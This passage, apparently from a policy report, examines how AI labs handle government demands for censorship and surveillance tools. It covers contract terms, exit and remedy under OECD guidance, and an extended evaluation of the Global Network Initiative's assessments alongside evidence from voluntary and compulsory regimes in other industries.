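Supporters of the standard say that voters can remove a government but not a technology company's board. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The practical worry is serious, since a commander cannot stop during an operation to discuss a supplier's terms. A department official testified that Anthropic's leaders had once proposed a similar arrangement, in which the department would call the company for permission to make an exception.

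In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, the human rights consultants Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) argue against the "all lawful use" standard. They say that national law may allow what human rights law forbids, and cite American rules that permit large-scale collection of data without a warrant. A government may also show that it does not intend to obey its own laws. Finally, they argue that a company that accepts the standard in the United States will find it harder to resist the same demand from a more repressive government.

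The communications ministry could sign an "all lawful use" contract, keep to every term and still use the classifier to jail people for jokes, because insulting the president is a crime in its country. For a lab with customers in many countries, this is a decisive objection to making legality the only limit.

A lab does not need to supervise each operation to limit how its tools are used. Both sides can agree on a short list of forbidden uses before signing, which leaves the government free to reject the terms and buy elsewhere. The lab should allow no exceptions that depend on a telephone call. Even a good list can be too narrow. Anthropic's surveillance limit, for example, covered only Americans, whereas human rights law protects people of every nationality.

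The dispute has since spread beyond the military. Allison-Hope and Levine report that the General Services Administration, which buys for US civilian agencies, drafted rules in March 2026 that would give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. A lab that signed such a clause might lose the right to suspend a customer or restrict how the customer uses its system.

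### When to leave

The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, for cases where attempts to reduce the harm have failed or could not work, or where the harm is too severe. Staying is often preferable if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. The company's leverage over the customer also affects the decision.

If a newspaper's owner joins the government and begins deleting readers' criticism, the lab could warn the editors, disable the tool's political category and offer to renew the contract only if an independent editor reviews deletions. It would leave if they refused. If a classifier helps the police find critics, the lab should suspend the service before negotiating, if it negotiates at all, because each month of negotiation could mean more arrests.

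A sudden exit would harm some customers, such as a hospital that shares a government-wide contract with the police. The lab can move these customers to a separate account before it closes the main one. It should also delete or retrieve the data and custom models it controls, to avoid repeating what Telenor did in Myanmar, where it left behind both its customers' records and its interception equipment. If the lab decides to stay, the OECD suggests that it explain the decision publicly.

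### Remedy for someone the tool helped to jail

If a court jails a blogger after a lab's custom classifier flagged a joke, the lab has contributed to the harm and owes remedy for its share. The OECD lists five forms of remedy, and the blogger may need several.

*Restitution* would restore the blogger's freedom. The lab cannot do this alone, but it can give the defence lawyers evidence about how the classifier works and how often it is wrong, and it can press the government to release the blogger. *Compensation* could cover lost earnings, legal fees and support for the family. *Rehabilitation* includes medical and psychological care after release. *Satisfaction* could be a public apology that admits what the lab did, and *guarantees of non-repetition* would include withdrawing the classifier and refusing similar orders.

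The lab should ask the blogger or a trusted representative before doing any of this. A public apology might help a campaign for the blogger's release, or it might lead prosecutors to add a charge of working with foreigners. Receiving money from an American company could be dangerous, so an established legal aid group may have to pass it on.

If the lab was only directly linked to the arrest, the OECD expects it to press the customer to provide remedy. Microsoft's published follow-up steps include nothing for the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored. A lab could prepare better by setting aside part of the price of every high-risk government contract. Five per cent of a $2 million contract would put $100,000 in a fund run by independent trustees. They could spend it on lawyers as soon as someone is arrested, without waiting for the lab to admit fault.

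## Have voluntary industry initiatives worked?

Voluntary initiatives can add an outside opinion to a lab's own judgment of how well it vets its customers and enforces its contracts. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the oldest one in the technology industry that deals with government demands. Its members include companies, civil society groups, academics and investors.

### How GNI began

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) grew out of controversies over American internet companies' conduct in China. In 2004, the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the government's instructions to the press before an anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. In January 2006, Google opened a censored search service in China. Members of Congress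 questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco the next month, and at another hearing in November 2007 Representative Tom Lantos called Yahoo's executives moral "pygmies".

The companies launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2008 after two years of negotiations with rights groups, academics and investors, according to a GNI fact sheet. Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders took part in the talks but declined to join because they thought the result was too weak.

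GNI's principles cover two rights, freedom of expression and privacy. Members promise to respect both when a government demands censorship or users' data. More detailed guidelines set out how to do this, for example by asking governments to put demands in writing, reading those demands narrowly and challenging any that go too far. GNI had 125 members by the end of 2025, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

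The Global Network Initiative (GNI) collects membership fees from companies and has received grants from foundations such as Ford and Omidyar Network. In 2024, it also began charging companies for arranging consultations with rights groups and other outsiders, including one for an unnamed international company in Myanmar. *GNI Annual Report 2024* lists six company representatives on the board, from Google, Meta, Nokia, Orange, Verizon and Yahoo, along with six from non-company groups and an independent chair and vice-chair. Companies therefore hold half the ordinary seats on the board that judges their fellow members, some of which are competitors.

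### How an assessment works

Suppose an AI lab joined GNI. After a year it would present a self-assessment to the board, and an outside assessor would then examine it every two or three years. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The lab chooses an assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited and negotiates the cost and timetable. GNI had 13 accredited assessors in 2024. They must be independent of the companies they assess.
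2. The assessor reviews the lab's policies and procedures using a standard list of questions. The lab may draft most of the answers itself, and the assessor then checks them.
3. The assessor examines about eight cases. GNI suggests that four concern government demands and at least two concern due diligence.
4. The lab reads the draft report twice, to correct mistakes and remove confidential information.
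5. A task force, which GNI picks at random from its Accountability Committee, questions the lab and the assessor and proposes a finding. The board makes the final decision.
6. GNI publishes the finding and a summary, but the lab can keep any non-public information out of it. The lab must also tell the public about the outcome within six months, in whatever format it likes.

Equipment vendors rarely receive government demands, so the Global Network Initiative (GNI) encourages them to present cases showing how they checked customers before a sale, especially government customers. A lab that sells classifiers could do the same. An assessor could follow a communications ministry's order for a classifier from the first form to the final decision and see whether a salesperson had overruled the reviewer.

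To pass, a company must convince the board that it is honestly trying to follow GNI's principles and is getting better at it. The board doesn't judge results, so a lab with good procedures could pass even if one of its classifiers had helped to jail a blogger.

### The results so far

In the first four cycles, GNI's board did not find that any company had fallen short:

| Cycle | Companies assessed | Companies that failed |
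|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | 0 |
| 2015/16 | 5 | 0 |
| 2018/19 | 11 | 0 |
| 2021/22 | 11 | 0 |

In the early cycles, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) described companies that passed its assessments as "compliant". Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* used the same language about Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments* explains that the word meant only that a company was making good faith efforts and trying to improve.

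The fifth cycle covers 14 companies, six of which completed their assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, MTN (an African phone company), Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Global Network Initiative, November 2026) describes what the assessors found. Verizon has a team of lawyers for human rights questions and requires a special review of high-risk demands. Google has placed its human rights council inside a larger compliance body and enlarged its human rights team. Meta has set thresholds that trigger a further assessment, and its staff can escalate problems as far as the chief executive.

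The three newcomers received the clearest criticism. GNI recommended that Zoom create a dedicated human rights function under senior management, and that MTN simplify its digital rights handbook so that local staff without expertise could use it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and relies heavily on volunteers, needed written procedures to make its responses to governments consistent. A lab can use this advice to avoid the same mistakes.

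Almost all of these findings are about how companies organise their work. They do not show how often Google refused a demand, or what happened to people whose data Verizon disclosed. Assessments of Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare took place in 2026, and GNI will publish the results in 2027.

A record of 30 passes and no failures is hard to interpret. Perhaps only companies that already behave well join, perhaps members fix problems before the assessor arrives, or perhaps the test is too easy. Suppose half of all members handle government demands well, half handle them badly, and every good company passes. If 95% of the bad ones pass too, a company that passes has only a 51% chance of being good (0.5 ÷ 0.975). If only 30% of the bad ones pass, the chance rises to 77% (0.5 ÷ 0.65). Because no company has failed, outsiders cannot tell which pass rate for bad companies is closer to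 the truth.

Telenor's record shows that a pass guarantees little. Telenor was one of the 11 companies in the 2018/19 cycle, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. In 2021, it gave Myanmar's military the call records of Zeya Thaw and many others. The pass may still have been correct, because Telenor did have procedures for reviewing individual requests. But it had no plan for full military rule, and a review of ordinary requests could easily miss that gap.

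### What the assessor does not see

Critics object that companies have too much say over what the assessor examines, since the company and its assessor agree on the cases. GNI responds that its non-company members can propose cases, and the assessor must list any that were left out and explain why. This works for public controversies, but rights groups can propose only cases they have heard of. The ministry's order would be confidential, so it would reach the assessor only if the lab volunteered it or someone leaked it.

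The assessor also depends on the company for information. According to the Global Network Initiative, a company may withhold material because of legal restrictions, lawyer-client confidentiality, users' privacy, contracts or competition. A secrecy clause in the ministry's contract could therefore keep the whole order out of the assessment. The assessor must report whether the company provided enough information and identify any gap that materially affected the work, but the public never sees that report.

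An assessor can't see more than the lab can. If a ministry runs a classifier on its own servers, the assessor can examine the lab's pre-sale checks but not how officials use the classifier.

GNI has good reasons for some of this secrecy. Its *Foster Accountability* explains that confidentiality lets assessors review internal documents and sensitive government requests. GNI's *Assessment Reports* says that GNI combines the cases it publishes and makes some of them anonymous to preserve companies' ability to resist excessive demands. If a government learned how Google had narrowed one of its orders, it could make the next one harder to narrow.

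This argument is much weaker for sales. A lab could publish how many government orders it refused in each region without teaching any government how to get around its objections. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) itself recommends, in its October 2025 *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, that AI companies publish the findings of their human rights due diligence.

### Secret orders

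In October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of American surveillance, the digital rights group EFF resigned from GNI, which it had belonged to since the start. EFF argued that secrecy laws prevented GNI's companies from telling other members what the US government was making them do, so it could no longer sign joint statements about the companies. GNI regretted the decision and continued to press governments for more transparency. In its first public assessment report, published three months later, GNI acknowledged that assessors had been unable to examine secret national security demands.

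The Yahoo case later strongly supported EFF's argument. In July 2016, GNI announced that Yahoo had passed its second assessment. That October, Reuters reported that in 2015 Yahoo had responded to a classified demand from US intelligence by secretly building software to search all its customers' incoming email for particular information. Yahoo called the article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. If the report was right, Yahoo had passed the assessment while running a programme that affected hundreds of millions of accounts.

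When a government has direct access to a company's network, as in TeliaSonera's case, the same gap remains, because the company receives no requests that an assessor could select as a case study. AI labs have begun to take classified contracts, and an assessor without a security clearance could not review how a lab checked those contracts.

### Does membership have consequences?

When a member falls short of its commitments, GNI can require corrective action and put the company under special review. It does not appear to have expelled any company for its conduct. Defenders of this approach can reasonably reply that an expelled company would escape scrutiny, while a member must at least answer questions from rights groups. But a company that expects to keep its membership whatever it does has less reason to refuse a profitable order. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries only after the US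 government threatened its supply of parts, a threat GNI has no power to make.

AppLogic Networks, Sandvine's successor, became a full member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in November 2026, according to GNI's *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (2026). GNI asks new companies for a self-assessment after their first year, so an independent assessment is unlikely before late 2027. Until then, membership shows that AppLogic has accepted GNI's principles and is willing to talk to critics, but not that it follows its own sales rules.

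GNI also does work that an assessment doesn't measure, such as coordinating its members' responses to network shutdowns in Gaza, Iran, Nepal and Tanzania in 2025. A phone company that objects on its own to a shutdown may fear losing its licence, but a joint statement doesn't single out one company for punishment. GNI has not shown whether any of these shutdowns ended sooner as a result.

### Which AI labs take part?

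Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), mainly because they joined as internet companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek appear not to be members. None of them is named in the announcements of new members from March 2024 to November 2025 in GNI's *Membership*, or in the autumn 2026 announcements in GNI's *News*.

Even for member companies, an assessment may not cover their AI models. The assessor and the company decide which lines of business matter most for expression and privacy, so a review of Google could deal mostly with search and email. The 2025 findings do include some AI products, and Zoom, for example, assesses the privacy risks of its AI features. But assessing the privacy risks of meeting summaries is very different from reviewing whether a model refuses to criticise a king.

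Anthropic joined a different voluntary body in 2025, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), along with TikTok, Snap and others, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT helps companies find and remove terrorist material. It expects members to commit publicly to human rights, but it does not assess how they respond to censorship demands. A lab that belongs only to GIFCT therefore gets help removing content but no outside review of whether it removes too much at a government's request.

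GNI has tried to make its work useful to AI companies, including those that aren't members. In its 2025 policy brief, it recommends that companies involve AI safety staff when assessing government demands. This makes sense because those staff would have to train the model to refuse new requests or write a new filter, and they may be the first to notice that a request for "safety" is about politics.

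GNI also holds discussions on new kinds of government demand. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises one about "reverse searches", in which the police ask an AI company to identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. In an American child-abuse case, investigators knew the exact words a suspect had typed into ChatGPT and used them to find the account. Abdalla considers that request appropriate and properly limited, but warns that the method could do harm without safeguards. A government could use it to find everyone who asked a chatbot how to organise a strike. A company can hand over only what it has kept and can link to a user, so its rules on storing conversations strongly affect what a government can obtain.

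GNI held further discussions in 2026 on how companies tell the public and their users about government demands (Ross 2026, *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*) and on due diligence for AI (Yang 2026, *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*). Such meetings spread good practice but do not commit anyone to following it.

### What labs promise on their own

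Google, Meta and Microsoft have each published a company-wide commitment to the UN Guiding Principles. The best-known promises from OpenAI and Anthropic are rules about how customers may use their models, such as Anthropic's ban on using them for government censorship. Those rules are more specific, so it is easier to check whether a particular order breaks them. But a general commitment covers the company's own conduct, including what it trains its models to refuse.

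A company can change either kind of promise without anyone else's permission. In 2018, Google listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, it removed the list. Google now says it will use oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A reviewer who could have used the old list to reject an order outright must now rely much more on judgment.

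The newest outside check on AI labs may not cover human rights. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. Until the standards are published, it is unclear whether auditors will have to examine a lab's government customers or only the safety of its models.

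### Advice and rankings

The UN human rights office started its B-Tech project in 2019 to explain how the UN Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. B-Tech publishes papers, including some on how customers use products, and brings companies together to discuss them. It has also published a classification of the human rights risks of generative AI. It does not grade companies or hear complaints, so its success depends on whether companies follow its advice.

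Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme now part of the World Benchmarking Alliance, scores large technology and telecom companies on what they publish about governance, expression and privacy. It has also drawn up standards for companies that offer generative AI. Anyone can check its scores against the published documents, but its researchers cannot examine companies' internal practices. Assessors for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can, but they publish little.

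Scores based on policies can also go out of date quickly. In April 2022, Twitter came first of 14 companies in the programme's ranking, with 56%. That November, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed its whole human rights team. The score accurately described Twitter's published policies, but those policies could not bind a new owner.

OECD Watch criticised the OECD's 2026 guidance for leaving many risks unnamed. A lab can therefore follow all six steps, leave censorship off its list of risks and still say that it has applied the guidance.

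### How could anyone measure success?

People who avoided jail because a company refused an order are much harder to count than policies, committees and members. Yahoo offers one example of changed conduct. After the Shi Tao case, it assessed the risks of expanding in Vietnam and decided to run its Vietnamese-language services from Singapore, where the Vietnamese police would find it harder to demand users' data. Nobody knows how many bloggers this decision protected.

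A refusal may also do little good if another supplier steps in. Websense kept its promise when it stopped updating Yemen's filters, but the country's main internet provider moved to Netsweeper. This would count as a success if the measure were the number of refusals, even though testing which websites Yemenis could open would show hardly any improvement.

No study appears to have estimated GNI's effect by comparing companies before and after they join with similar companies that stay outside. If, for example, members' compliance with government demands fell from 80% to 65% after they joined, while the outsiders' fell from 80% to 75%, membership might account for 10 points of the members' 15-point fall. The outsiders' fall suggests that the other 5 points would have happened anyway. This estimate could still be wrong, because companies that join may already have been planning to improve, and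 compliance should rise when governments send more reasonable demands.

### Evidence from other industries

A voluntary programme in the chemical industry had discouraging results. American manufacturers created Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to reduce pollution, but for many years the programme did not require outside certification. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared over 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, using emissions that companies had to report to the government. Plants whose owners belonged to the programme polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants outside it. King and Lenox (2000) had earlier found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

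Perhaps some companies joined Responsible Care for its reputation and then felt less pressure to change. GNI has used outside assessors since its first cycle, which is an important difference. But Responsible Care shows that membership can go with worse conduct, so a list of members is weak evidence of good conduct.

Germany tested voluntary due diligence. In 2016, its government asked companies with more than 500 employees to assess and reduce human rights risks, and said it would consider a law if fewer than half had done so by 2020. Researchers sent a questionnaire to about 2,250 of these companies in the final year, and 455 gave usable answers. Only 13% to 17% of those 455 met the government's standard. The true share was probably lower, since companies that had done nothing had little reason to reply. Germany passed a law requiring due diligence in 2021.

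A 2020 study for the European Commission found somewhat better results with an easier question. Of the 334 businesses that answered, 37% said their due diligence covered all human rights and environmental impacts, but nobody checked their answers.

Some evidence on whether a legal duty works better comes from France. Two French campaign groups, Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire, identified 263 companies that they believed the duty of vigilance law covered in 2021, and found that 44 of them (17%) had not published a plan, the law's most basic requirement. Comparing the roughly 83% that had published one with Germany's 13% to 17% would exaggerate the law's effect, because publishing a plan takes far less work than carrying out due diligence properly.

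French courts can order a company to improve a poor due diligence plan. In December 2023, a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to map its risks better and to use that map to check its subcontractors. A trade union had brought the case after reports that subcontractors were employing undocumented workers. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. A voluntary initiative cannot force an unwilling company to make such changes, but nobody has shown how much workers gained from the ruling.

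The best evidence that compulsory measures can reduce harm comes from a narrower rule. Since 2010, US law has required publicly traded mine owners to include safety violations in their financial reports. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. The records were already public elsewhere, so the drop in injuries seems to come from putting them in front of investors.

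The researchers could measure this because mines must report every injury to a regulator. No equivalent register exists for censorship or political arrests, and an imprisoned blogger may never learn which company's classifier found the post. Complaints give a partial but discouraging picture. In *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), OECD Watch examined 250 complaints that communities, individuals and campaign groups had made to national contact points over 15 years. Only 35 (14%) led to some remedy.

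Better data would have to come from outside the companies. OONI, an internet censorship measurement project that joined GNI in August 2025, already has volunteers in many countries test which websites they can open. Researchers could test chatbots similarly by sending the same political questions every month from different countries. They could also search court files for mentions of automated flagging. Neither method would count every victim, but both would show whether a company's new policy had changed anything for the people it was supposed to protect.
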